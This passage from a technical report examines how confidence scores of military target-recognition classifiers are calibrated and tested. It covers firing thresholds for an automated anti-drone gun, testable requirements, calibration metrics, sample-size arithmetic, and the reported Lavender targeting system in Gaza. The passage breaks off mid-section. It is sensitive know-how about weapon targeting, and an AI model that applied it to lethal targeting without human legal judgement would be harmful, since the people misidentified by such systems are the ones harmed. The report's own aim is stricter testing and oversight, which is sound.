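If the authority judges a wrongful engagement to be 99 times worse than a miss, the threshold is 99 / (99 + 1) = 0.99. A ratio of 9 gives 0.90, and a ratio of 999 gives 0.999. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the authority does not have to assign a value to each outcome. It only has to decide how many hostile drones it would let through to avoid one wrongful engagement.

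The formula omits the cost of ammunition. If each engagement has a fixed cost c, the threshold rises to (C_wrong + c) / (C_wrong + C_miss), and once c exceeds C_miss the system should never fire. The formula also assigns the same cost to every wrongful engagement, although shooting down a helicopter is far worse than shooting a gull. This is a good reason to protect crewed aircraft by separate means. Finally, the formula compares firing now only with never firing. When a drone is still three kilometres away, the system can wait for a better image with little added risk, so it makes sense to require a higher score at long range.

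The threshold applies to each track's score, while the 1% limit applies to the average error among all tracks above the threshold. If the scores are calibrated, tracks scored exactly 0.99 are wrong 1% of the time and those with higher scores are wrong less often, so a threshold of 0.99 keeps the average below 1%. With a ratio of 9, the threshold would be 0.90 and the average error above it could exceed 1%, so the programme would have to check and raise the threshold if it did.

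Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, object to this way of thinking in general. They argue that turning complex, context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds can narrow human judgement and steer commanders towards the machine's choice. The objection is strong against using the formula to decide whether expected civilian harm is excessive, because the law leaves that to a commander's judgement in each case. It is weaker against the depot's threshold, because a gun that fires automatically has a threshold whether or not anyone has weighed wrongful engagements against misses. A developer who picks 0.90 because it looks high has in effect decided that a wrongful engagement is only nine times as bad as a miss. With the formula, the authority can at least see that choice and reject it.

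Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, gives a moral reason to want reliable numbers. Commanders have to predict the good and the harm an attack will do, and better predictions can reduce the harm. Chapa concludes that armed forces have a duty to reduce the uncertainty AI adds, by improving the algorithms and by training commanders to recognise when the algorithms fail. A score that is wrong five times more often than it implies adds to that uncertainty without any warning on the commander's screen.

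### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the depot's gun engages 100 tracks, all scored 0.99. On average, one engagement will be wrongful if the scores are calibrated, but five will be if the classifier is overconfident and scores of 0.99 are right only 95% of the time.

If a miss counts as 1 unit of harm, a wrongful engagement counts as 99. With calibrated scores, the 100 engagements stop 99 drones and include one wrongful engagement, so they prevent 99 units of harm and cause 99. The two should be equal exactly at the threshold. With the overconfident classifier, the engagements prevent 95 units of harm and cause 495. By the authority's own values, the depot would have been better off with the gun switched off. A true probability of 0.95 justifies firing only if a wrongful engagement is at most 19 times as bad as a miss, but the authority's values make it 99 times as bad.

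A stricter threshold makes the mismatch larger. If the authority had asked for 0.999 and outputs above that threshold were still right only 95% of the time, errors would be 50 times as common as the scores imply. Raising the threshold further helps only if wrong outputs score lower than right ones, and in an overconfident network both may score close to 1.0.

Underconfidence causes missed engagements. If tracks scored 0.97 are in fact hostile 99.5% of the time, the gun holds fire when it should shoot, and drones reach the ammunition. People may die from that too. A limit on wrongful engagements does not restrict misses, so the remedy is a requirement on how many hostile drones the system must catch.

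### Which error to bound

The most familiar requirement is a limit on expected calibration error, the average gap between scores and results over groups of outputs with similar scores. This average can be small even when the classifier causes too many wrongful engagements. Suppose the depot's test has 1,000 tracks. The classifier scores 900 of them low, and those scores match the results exactly. It scores the other 100 at 0.99, and 95 of them are hostile. The gap in the second group is 0.04, but the group makes up only a tenth of the tracks, so the average is 0.004. The classifier would meet a requirement of "calibration error below 0.03" while causing five times the permitted number of wrongful engagements.

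Circular error probable, a measure of bomb accuracy that Chapa describes, has a similar limitation. It is the radius within which half of a weapon's bombs fall. American crews reduced it from about 1,200 feet in the Second World War to 25 feet for laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. The measure is useful, but it doesn't show where the other half land, and those bombs are more likely to hit homes.

A bound on average calibration error is still useful where software uses the whole range of scores. The depot's command software, for example, might use scores of 0.3 and 0.6 to choose which track the camera examines next, or combine them with data from another radar. The average is also a quick way to compare two candidate models, and it can give an early sign that a new version has changed. The bound should be an additional requirement and should not be used to decide whether the gun may fire.

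For that decision, the best choice is a one-sided bound on the error above the threshold. Of the tracks scored 0.99 or more, at most 1% may be anything other than hostile drones. The bound is one-sided because a classifier that is right 99.8% of the time at a score of 0.99 does no harm, though an expected calibration error would penalize the classifier for the gap.

A gun with one fixed threshold does not need a calibrated score. Testers can raise the threshold until errors fall below 1%, without treating the score as a probability. This procedure fails when a commander changes the threshold during an attack, or when other software treats a score of 0.99 as a probability, because the test covered only one setting. If either is expected, the programme should apply the bound at every threshold it will allow. At a threshold of 0.95, for example, no more than 5% of the tracks scoring above it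 may be wrong.

An overall bound can still hide bad conditions. Levy and Perl suggest dividing the permitted risk among conditions and weighting each by how often it occurs. Applied to the depot, the sum might look like this:

| Condition | Share of engagements | Error rate above the threshold | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear day | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Clear night | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |
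| Rain or fog | 5% | 6% | 0.3% |
| All | 100% | | 1.0% |

The total just meets the limit, but in fog the gun's error rate is six times what the authority intended. An enemy who notices will attack in fog. So the requirement needs a second, looser limit for each condition, say 3%. This limit cannot be as tight as the overall one for every combination of condition and object type, because each combination needs its own test tracks. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, asks developers whether their training data represent every class well enough to reach the needed success rate. If the data do not do so for a class, the claim should exclude that class and the gun should not rely on the classifier for it.

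### The requirement in full

The requirement must count each track once, at the moment it would trigger the gun, because counting every score can hide wrongful engagements. The classifier rescores a track several times a second, and the gun fires the first time a score reaches 0.99. Suppose 100 drones each produce 99 scores at or above that threshold, and 100 gulls each produce one as they bank into the sun. Only 100 of the 10,000 high scores are wrong, which is exactly 1%, but the gun would fire at 200 objects, and half of them would be gulls.

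With that settled, the full text can stand beside the sort of sentence that often appears in specifications:

| Element | Vague version | Testable version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error limit | "Confidence scores shall be well calibrated" | Of the tracks whose "hostile drone" score reaches 0.99, no more than 1% overall, and no more than 3% in any listed condition, shall be anything other than hostile drones. Each track counts once, when its score first reaches 0.99. |
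| Usefulness | None | At least 80% of hostile drones shall reach a score of 0.99 before they come within 800 metres. |
| Stated operating conditions | "in all operational environments" | The limits apply to the radar and camera installed at the depot, at ranges from 800 metres to 3 kilometres, for the object types in the annex, in clear daylight, clear night, and rain or fog. One track in five is a hostile drone. |
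| Sample | "using representative data" | An independent team shall record at least 1,500 tracks that reach 0.99, in the proportions expected in service. It shall add tracks until each condition has at least 300; these count only towards the limit for their condition. The developer shall not have seen any of the data. |
| Statistical confidence | "with high confidence" | The results shall show that the classifier meets each limit, with one-sided 95% confidence. |
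| Action on failure | "Deficiencies shall be addressed" | If the test does not show this, the gun shall not fire until an operator has identified the track by other means. The same rule applies outside the stated conditions, and after any change to the model, sensors or threshold until the system passes a new test on fresh data. |

A developer and a customer might never agree on whether a classifier meets the vague version of the requirement. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory Dstl, note that claims such as "the system is adequately safe" are too vague for evidence to support or refute. They break such claims down until evidence can settle each part, and they ask whether requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

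The depot's text is defined well enough that two teams with the same data should reach the same verdict. For example, the 95% confidence level allows at most 8 errors in the 1,500 tracks, or 3 in a set of 300. It also means that the classifier needs an error rate of about half the limit to have a decent chance of passing. The usefulness line is included because a classifier that never triggered the gun would otherwise break no limit.

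Validity is harder to establish. Bloomfield and colleagues look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail even though the evidence looks good. For example, the test team may have launched all its hostile drones from the east, and the classifier may have learned the direction. Or hostile drones may make up one track in fifty at the depot rather than one in five, which would raise the share of engagements that are wrongful even if the classifier treated each object the same way. Nagy adds other questions, such as whether the data are real or simulated and whether an independent group will review them. Simulated backgrounds often lack realistic noise, and Nagy names this as a main cause of poor performance in the field.

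The text also covers only the objects in its annex and does not mention deliberate deception. Levy and Perl exclude attacks from their method, which models failures as random, but a weapons programme cannot exclude them. The annex should specify which decoys and disguises the test includes, so that commanders know which deceptions are untested.

The rule on failure puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the system, and the gun needs an operator until the system passes. Shoker and Dorsey likewise call for proof before deployment in military targeting, rather than a search for evidence of harm afterwards. They would also test the operators, interfaces and pace of work together with the model, because people behave differently when they have seconds to handle each of thousands of outputs. The same concern applies to the depot's fallback, because an operator who has to identify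 40 tracks in two minutes may approve whatever the classifier suggests.

### A correct label is not a lawful target

A score of 0.99 for "hostile drone" reflects how often similar tracks had that label in the test data. The camera records a shape and a flight path, but not who is flying the drone or why. Under the laws of war, an object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage. Knowing the type is nearly enough to decide this for a long-range attack drone with no civilian use, but not for a shop-bought quadcopter, which soldiers on both sides, farmers and reporters all fly. If the test team labelled every quadcopter from the east as hostile, the classifier could be perfectly calibrated against those labels and the system could still fire on a news crew's drone.

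A drone that is certainly hostile may still be over a school playground when the gun is ready to fire. The commander has to consider where the wreckage and shells will land, and the classifier has no data on that. Because the depot's gun fires automatically, the commander has to make those judgements beforehand, when deciding when to switch on the automatic mode and which parts of the sky it may cover. A more modest label, such as "attack-type drone", would make it harder to mistake the score for a legal opinion.

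A score falls much further short of establishing that a target is lawful when the target is a person. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the Israeli military had used a machine-learning system of that name to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that during the first weeks of the war officers could adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

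Lavender reportedly gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says the score measures how closely a person statistically resembles known militants, and that it is produced by a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch (2024) reached a similar view of the method from a 2023 presentation by an Israeli officer. The organisation believes the tool presented was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

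If that is right, nobody should read a score of 90 as a 90% probability. The training data contain a list of known militants and a large unlabelled population, which may include other militants. A model trained to separate the two groups estimates the chance that a person is on the list. To estimate the chance that the person is a militant, the developer has to divide that estimate by the share of all militants who are on the list. If the list holds one militant in four, a 0.2 chance of being on it means a 0.8 chance of being a militant. Nobody knows that share with any certainty, and the correction works only if the known militants are typical of the unknown ones.

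Abraham's sources also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had marked, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. The form of the check was sensible, since it measured the error above the threshold rather than an average over the whole population. But the report mentions no limit fixed in advance, so the measured rate seems to have become the standard. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked by mistake. The system was probably wrong more often than average about the people just above the threshold, so by the cost formula, accepting them as targets means treating a wrongful attack as at most nine times worse than missing a militant. That ratio does not include the harm to relatives who were at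 home during the bombings.

The 90% figure also applies only to the threshold used during the check. Human Rights Watch notes that officers reportedly set the threshold, and Abraham's sources said the number of people marked kept changing with how broadly a Hamas operative was defined. Abraham later called the threshold arbitrary in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate would probably rise above 10%. The depot's requirement would have forced a new test after any change of threshold.

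A more accurate check would not have settled the legal question. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its military wing, and Abraham reports that the system sometimes marked people with a loose connection to militants or none. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian, while a system that scores a whole population and marks everyone above a threshold creates the opposite presumption.

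The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. The IDF's rules require a human analyst to identify each target and an authorised officer to approve the identification, and neither may rely solely on a database entry. The IDF also calls the claim that the system selects targets autonomously "completely false".

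The military's statement mostly sets out what the rules require, while the officers described what people did under pressure, so the two accounts partly concern different things. They still conflict on whether the system predicts who is a militant. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems. The military says the tools reduce the risk of errors, but its statement gives no error rate, threshold or test result.

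## Measuring calibration and deciding whether a model passes

To check a requirement like the depot's, testers run the classifier on objects whose identity they know and compare its scores with those identities. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), written at the British defence company QinetiQ, lists 82 ways to express that comparison as a number. Testers in a weapons programme need only a handful of these metrics, but they have to know what each one does not measure.

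### Comparing scores with results

Testers sort the outputs into bins, which are groups with similar confidence scores. For each bin, they calculate the mean confidence and the accuracy, the share of outputs that were correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence. Scores are calibrated where the points lie on the diagonal and overconfident where they fall below it. Each point needs an error bar, because the measured accuracy of a small bin can differ greatly from the true accuracy by chance.

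Take a test with 1,000 outputs in three groups:

| Outputs | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Standard error of the accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.012 |
| 250 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| 150 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.038 |

The gap in the top group is nearly six times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. The other two gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

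Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total. The example gives 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.0525.

Suppose the weapon acts only on the top group. The scores imply an error rate of 3%, or 18 errors in 600 outputs, but the testers counted 60 errors, or 10%. As in the depot's test, this difference is not visible in the average.

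Maximum calibration error uses the largest gap in any group instead of the average. Here it is 0.07, and it comes from the group that matters. Valdenegro-Toro suggests this measure for risk-averse uses, because an average can hide a large error. However, it can be unreliable when groups are small. If the test had also produced ten outputs scored around 0.55, and three of them were right, those ten images alone would have made the largest gap rise to 0.25. Lane warns that with small test sets the result depends heavily on where the testers draw the boundaries between groups.

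Both measures also fail to show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident. A signed version, which keeps the sign of each gap when adding them, gives −0.0465 for the example, and the minus sign means that the classifier is overconfident overall. A gap of 0.01 counts as small in all three measures wherever it occurs, but it may be serious at the top of the range. If outputs scored 0.999 are right 99% of the time, the gap is only 0.009, but the weapon makes ten times as many errors as the scores imply.

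### Brier score and log loss

Two older measures score each output separately and need no groups. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the mean squared difference between the score c and the result y, where y is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

If every output in the example had its group's mean score, the Brier score would be 0.127. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.003 of that. The rest comes from the classifier's mistakes and would remain if its scores were perfectly calibrated. A more accurate classifier can therefore get a better Brier score even if it is less well calibrated. Of the three imaginary classifiers that each judged 200 objects, the calibrated one that scored everything 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.21, while the overconfident one that scored everything 0.99 has a better, lower score of 0.098.

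Log loss is the average of −ln(c) for right outputs and −ln(1 − c) for wrong ones, where c is the model's confidence score. A right output scored 0.97 adds 0.03, a wrong one adds 3.5, and a wrong output scored 0.9999 adds 9.2. This heavy penalty for confident errors suits weapons, where such errors do the most harm. But a wrong output scored exactly 1.0 makes the loss infinite, and Lane points out that a single mislabelled example can dominate the result. If an annotator has marked one drone as a gull, log loss may penalise the better classifier. Testers should look at the images behind the largest losses before they compare two models.

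Developers can use both measures to choose between models tested on the same data. Neither works well as a pass mark, because nobody can convert a log loss of 0.38 into a number of wrongful engagements.

### How grouping changes the answer

Grouping can make ECE too low. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors within a group can cancel, as when underconfident scores at noon offset overconfident ones at dusk. Lane describes research with a similar effect, in which scores tended to be too low for examples that resembled many others and too high for unusual ones.

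Grouping can also make ECE too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier's scores are all close to 0.9. If testers sort 1,000 of its outputs into ten equal groups, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.024. With fifty groups of 20, the average gap is about 0.05, so the classifier would fail a limit of 0.03. More data reduces this effect, so ECE figures from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare. Lane cites an analysis in which even the better versions of ECE needed at least 500 samples to reliably detect an error of 10%, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%.

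*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that for a squared version of the measure, this bias fades only if the number of groups grows more slowly than the sample. One rule it cites makes the number of groups proportional to the cube root of the sample size, which would mean about ten groups for 1,000 outputs and 22 for 10,000. In synthetic tests, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that ECE moved by up to 0.02 as the number of equal-width groups rose from 5 to 50, but stayed stable when each group held the same number of outputs. A contract that limits ECE should therefore fix the grouping and the sample size in advance, so that the supplier can't pick whichever grouping passes.

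Some measures do not use groups. One family fits a smooth curve to the results and measures its distance from the diagonal, though someone usually has to choose how smooth to make the curve. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a function that corrects the scores and uses that function to estimate the error. For the ordinary absolute gap, the estimate is unbiased as long as the function moves every score in the right direction, even if by the wrong amount.

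Another family of measures sorts the outputs by score, keeps a running total of the differences between scores and results, and reports the largest total, which is about 0.047 in the example. These measures have no parameters to tune, which Lane sees as an advantage when a regulator has to check compliance. Lane is more doubtful about measures that rely on random sampling, because two assessors with the same data could get different values.

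The decision to fire requires only a count of the errors above the threshold, not these methods, but it is hard to know how far to trust that count.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the true error rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers need enough trials that a classifier with a 1% error rate would get through without an error no more than 5% of the time:

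0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

That means 299 trials. Each error raises the number:

| Errors seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

A trial here is a track that reaches the threshold. If only one track in ten does, the team has to record nearly 3,000 tracks to get 299 trials. It has to repeat this for every condition with its own limit, so 20 combinations of weather and object type would take at least 5,980 trials at a limit of 1%.

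The minimum is also a poor plan because a good classifier can easily fail it. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. The same classifier has about a two-in-three chance of passing the depot's test, which allows 8 errors in 1,500 tracks. A supplier confident in its model should therefore prefer the larger test.

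The right unit for measuring failure depends on the weapon. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, separates systems that run continuously, where engineers usually state failures per hour, from systems that respond to a demand, where they state the probability of failure per demand. The depot's classifier is closer to the second type because the gun fires at individual tracks. A tracker that has to hold a target throughout a dive is closer to the first, so testing it on a thousand one-second clips would not show that it can hold a target for a minute.

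### Frames, copies and simulations

The arithmetic works only if the trials are independent, and video frames of one target are not. Consecutive frames show the same truck under the same net, in the same light and from almost the same angle. If the classifier misclassifies the truck as a missile launcher in one frame, it will probably make the same error in the next.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

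effective n = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ten tracks have 100 frames each and the correlation between errors in frames of the same track is 0.9, the 1,000 frames are worth about 11 independent trials. A team that counted frames could report 1,000 trials without an error and claim an error rate below 0.3%, but ten tracks without an error show only that the rate is below 26%.

Counting tracks may still overstate the number of independent samples. If one pilot flies the same drone past the same camera thirty times in an afternoon, all thirty tracks share the same weather, paint and pilot habits. The team needs data from different aircraft, pilots and days, and if it calculates error bars by resampling, it should resample whole days or sorties.

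Altered copies of real images have a similar limitation. Levy and Perl use a method called RoMA, which makes many slightly changed versions of an image and estimates how often a change would produce the wrong label. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, small enough for researchers to calculate the true probability, the estimates were off by less than 1%. But testing a thousand altered copies of one photograph of a tank measures only how stable the label is for that photograph, not how well the model recognizes other tanks.

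Simulation can supply a thousand tanks, in fog and from low angles, at little cost. It helps the team find failures, which they can then try to reproduce with real sensors, and decide where to use scarce flying hours. It can't replace the 299 trials. If 100,000 simulated gulls produce no errors, the error rate in the simulator is below 0.003%, but the error rate on real gulls could be 2% because their wings reflect radar differently from the simulated ones.

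The team can test this by recreating real tracks in the simulator and comparing the model's scores on the real and simulated versions. If real gulls score around 0.6 and their simulated copies around 0.2, the simulated results should not count towards a pass. Close agreement is reassuring only for conditions in which the team has real tracks to compare, and the team usually wants the simulator for conditions in which it has none.

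### Why detectors need their own measures

A classifier gives one answer for each image, but a detector searches a whole scene and can return any number of boxes, each with a label and a score. An object the detector misses has no box and therefore no score, so ordinary ECE leaves it out. A detector that misses half the trucks in a column can still have a perfect ECE on the other half.

Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) show in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* that expected calibration error (ECE) can badly mislead testers of object detectors. The detectors they study return hundreds of boxes per image. Training gives each object one box with a calibrated score and pushes the other boxes' scores towards zero, even when those boxes are accurate. In use, nobody can tell which box is the calibrated one, so a filter has to choose, often by dropping every box below a fixed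 score. Testers who judge the filter by ECE will prefer one that discards nearly every box. Park and colleagues propose averaging the error over real objects instead of boxes, so that missed objects count against the detector.

*A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) offers other measures that include missed objects. Lane explains that one of them treats every miss as a false detection with a score of 1.0. That measure is useful for comparing detectors, but it combines missed drones and wrongful engagements into one number, and the authority at the depot gave them very different weights. Separate limits, like those in the depot's requirement, are easier to act on.

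The second complication is that a box can have the right label but be in the wrong place. Testers usually measure overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Detection ECE, the most common measure, counts a box as correct if the overlap exceeds a set value, often 0.5, and then compares confidence scores with the share of correct boxes. Localisation-aware ECE multiplies that share by the average overlap, so a high score on a badly placed box counts as overconfidence.

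A detector's precision may vary across the image, so detection ECE can also group boxes by position and size. Lane notes that detectors are generally worse calibrated near the edges. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), which introduced detection ECE, gives an example in which a correction that ignored position had a better plain ECE (1.1%) than one that used it (2.2%). Finer grouping needs much more data, because dividing each of five properties into five groups makes 3,125 cells, most of which will be nearly empty.

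These choices can change which method performs best. Kuzucu et al. (2024) found in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that, under the evaluation they consider proper, a correction that takes little compute and is applied after training beat a leading method built into training by more than 7 points of detection ECE on COCO, a public set of everyday photographs. Accuracy cannot replace any of these measures. *Beyond Classification* (2023) called modern detectors "intrinsically miscalibrated" and found two that were equally precise on medium-sized objects but differed in calibration.

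### Results on infrared, radar and overhead images

Zhang and Su (2026) report the most detailed public results for drone imagery in *Correctness Metric Matters*. They trained a common detector, YOLOv8, to find people in infrared images taken from drones at 60 to 130 metres. On average, a person takes up less than a thousandth of the image. The dataset is civilian, but the task is close to a military one.

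Overlap is an unreliable test for boxes of that size. If a predicted box is two pixels too far to one side and one pixel too high, the overlap is about 0.87 for a box of 32 by 96 pixels but only 0.30 for one of 4 by 12, so the small box counts as wrong even though it sits on the person. Zhang and Su compared overlap with a measure based on the distance between the boxes in pixels. With a cut-off of 0.5 for both, 80.2% of the boxes that the training software had matched to a person were right by overlap and 97.1% by distance. A programme should choose its definition of a correct box according to how the box will be used. For a munition that homes in on the centre of the box, the distance from the true centre matters more than the overlap.

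How testers average the results matters just as much. Zhang and Su grouped images by how clearly people stood out from the background. When every box had equal weight, the images with the least contrast had by far the lowest calibration error, at 0.039 against 0.074 for the clearest. When every image had equal weight, the low-contrast images had slightly the highest error, at 0.119 against 0.116. The low-contrast images produced many false boxes with low scores. Those scores were nearly correct, so in the per-box average their small errors diluted the errors that mattered. Zhang and Su prefer to weight images equally because an operator looks at images, and an image with twenty false boxes should not count twenty times.

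They also cut people out of low-contrast images and pasted them onto high-contrast backgrounds. This raised the scores by 0.15 on average compared with pasting them onto other low-contrast backgrounds, even though the person's pixels had not changed. Moving people from high-contrast images to low-contrast backgrounds lowered the scores by 0.11. The two comparisons had only 44 and 36 cases, but the result suggests that tests of a person or vehicle detector have to cover the backgrounds where it will be used as well as the targets.

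*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) combined optical and radar satellite data to classify each pixel for land mapping. It found that other methods were consistently overconfident in cloudy regions, while its own stayed close to calibrated. The study did not cover target recognition, but averaging calibration over clear and cloudy regions would hide the same kind of problem in a target recogniser.

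Radar has had less attention. *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021) applied ECE to a radar classifier, so the method can be used on radar, but public calibration figures for military radar targets are hard to find. Researchers who assess a military detector may concentrate on accuracy. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried a certification process on a detector of military and civilian vehicles for surveillance aircraft. They name precision, recall, accuracy and mean average precision, a standard summary of how well a detector finds objects, as their performance measures. Some of the data had no record of lighting or weather, so nobody could have checked the scores separately for dusk or rain.

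### Pass, fail or "not shown"

A test of a limit has three possible outcomes. If even the top of the plausible range for the error rate is below the limit, the classifier passes. If even the bottom of the range is above it, the classifier fails. In between, the test has not settled the question, and the verdict should be "not shown". For the depot's limit of 1%, with 1,500 tracks and one-sided 95% confidence each way, the rule is:

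| Errors among 1,500 tracks | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 8 | Pass |
| 9 to 22 | Not shown |
| 23 or more | Fail |

A classifier with a true error rate of 1.3% could easily make only fifteen errors, an observed rate of exactly 1% that many people would call a pass. The classifier in the 1,000-output example clearly fails if its limit is the 3% that its scores imply, because 60 errors in 600 put the true rate at 8% or more.

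The gun must not fire without an operator after either a "fail" or a "not shown", but the two results call for different work. After a fail, the developer has to change the model or the threshold. After "not shown", the model may be good enough, and the team may only need more data. Before collecting more, the team should decide how much to add and how to judge the combined result. If it adds 100 tracks at a time and stops as soon as the result is a pass, a classifier that breaks the limit will have a much higher than 5% chance of eventually passing.

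The verdict is also "not shown" for any condition the team could not test. Smith and colleagues want the final report to list whatever the assessors could not examine, and the resulting risk. If there were no flights in snow, the report should mark snow "not shown" instead of omitting it, because a reader may assume that an omitted condition passed.

Some statistical tests assume that the classifier is perfectly calibrated unless the data show otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. With 40 tracks, such a test will rarely detect miscalibration, and a supplier can then write that it "found no significant miscalibration". Lane points out that with very large samples, these tests reject every real classifier, however small its error. A limit on calibration error, checked with a confidence bound, avoids both problems.

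A pass applies only to the limit and the range of inputs that the authority fixed beforehand. Levy and Perl add that a later test against the same limit and range of inputs can overturn it. The pass also applies only to the classifier, while Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system.

### How tests mislead

The most common fault is tuning on the test set. A developer tries ten thresholds on the same 300 tracks, keeps the one with the fewest errors and reports that result as if it came from fresh data. Choosing the best of several models can also produce a misleading result, even without any intent to cheat. If ten candidate models each have an error rate exactly at the limit, and each is tested on its own test set with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A programme that submits only the winner should retest it on data not used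 to choose it.

A less obvious version of this fault comes from how developers split their data. If they shuffle all the frames from a week of flights and set aside a fifth for testing, nearly every test frame has a close neighbour in the training set. The classifier can then score well by memorising particular trucks. Smith and colleagues ask assessors to check the split for biases of time and place. The simplest safeguard is to test on frames of other vehicles, taken on other days and at other sites.

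Pooling results from easy conditions with those from hard ones is harder to spot because every number in the report can be correct. Twenty errors in 1,000 difficult tracks is a rate of 2%, twice the depot's limit. If the team adds 3,000 tracks from clear days and the classifier gets them all right, the rate falls to 0.5% and the classifier passes. The remedy is to weight each condition by how often it will occur in use, as the depot's overall limit does. Zhao calls the description of those frequencies an operational profile. In a war, the profile is partly a guess, and the enemy can change how often each condition occurs.

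Combining scores after testing can also hide a bad result. Sridhar and colleagues combine the scores for development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management into a total out of 100, and call a total of 90 or more "optimal assurance". They propose this only for systems of low criticality, where it may do little harm. If a weapon were scored this way, high marks for version control could offset low marks for a classifier that is wrong 6% of the time in fog. A test report should list the number of tracks, the number of errors and the verdict separately for each condition, and a single verdict of "fail" or "not shown" should keep the gun from firing by itself in that condition.

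## Correcting confidence scores and keeping them valid in the field

If a classifier fails its calibration test, its developer can often correct the scores in seconds without changing the network's weights. Keeping the scores calibrated is much harder, because every correction depends on a set of labelled images, and objects in the field may look different from those images or turn up in different proportions.

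### Why training inflates the scores

Most classifiers learn by reducing log loss, which for one training image is −ln of the score on the right label. The image with logits of 3.0 for "tank", 1.5 for "truck" and 0.2 for "bus" has a score of 0.78 for "tank", so if it does show a tank, the loss is 0.25. Doubling all three logits leaves the label unchanged but raises the score to 0.95 and cuts the loss to 0.05. Once a network labels nearly every training image correctly, training can keep reducing the loss just by making the logits larger. In 2017, Guo and colleagues gave this explanation of overconfidence. On new images some labels are wrong, and larger logits raise the scores of those labels too.

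*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) gives a similar explanation. If the last layer can completely separate the training classes, training often makes its weights very large, which inflates the scores.

The extra training can improve accuracy. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images got worse. A developer who keeps the most accurate version may therefore be keeping an overconfident one.

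Guo and colleagues also found larger calibration errors in deeper and wider networks, but later work makes it less clear that size is the cause. Lane cites an analysis showing that even logistic regression, a very small model, is overconfident when it has plenty of data. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) tracked calibration throughout the training of a small image network. With one training algorithm, calibration error on the training images fell almost to zero while the network remained severely overconfident on test images. A supplier's calibration figure measured on training data therefore doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated on new data.

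Some recent networks are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three current designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a large public set of web photographs, and found that the current designs were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. A programme therefore can't assume it knows whether a new network will be overconfident or underconfident.

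Developers can improve calibration by changing how they train the model. For example, label smoothing lowers the target score for the right label from 1 to something like 0.97, and entropy regularisation penalises very confident outputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found that combining the two halved calibration error on two of their eight tasks when the data had shifted. *h-calibration* (2025) objects that such methods require retraining and reduce accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues saw little difference in accuracy, but concluded that developers don't need these methods if they correct the scores after training.

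### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by the same number T, called the temperature, before the softmax step:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

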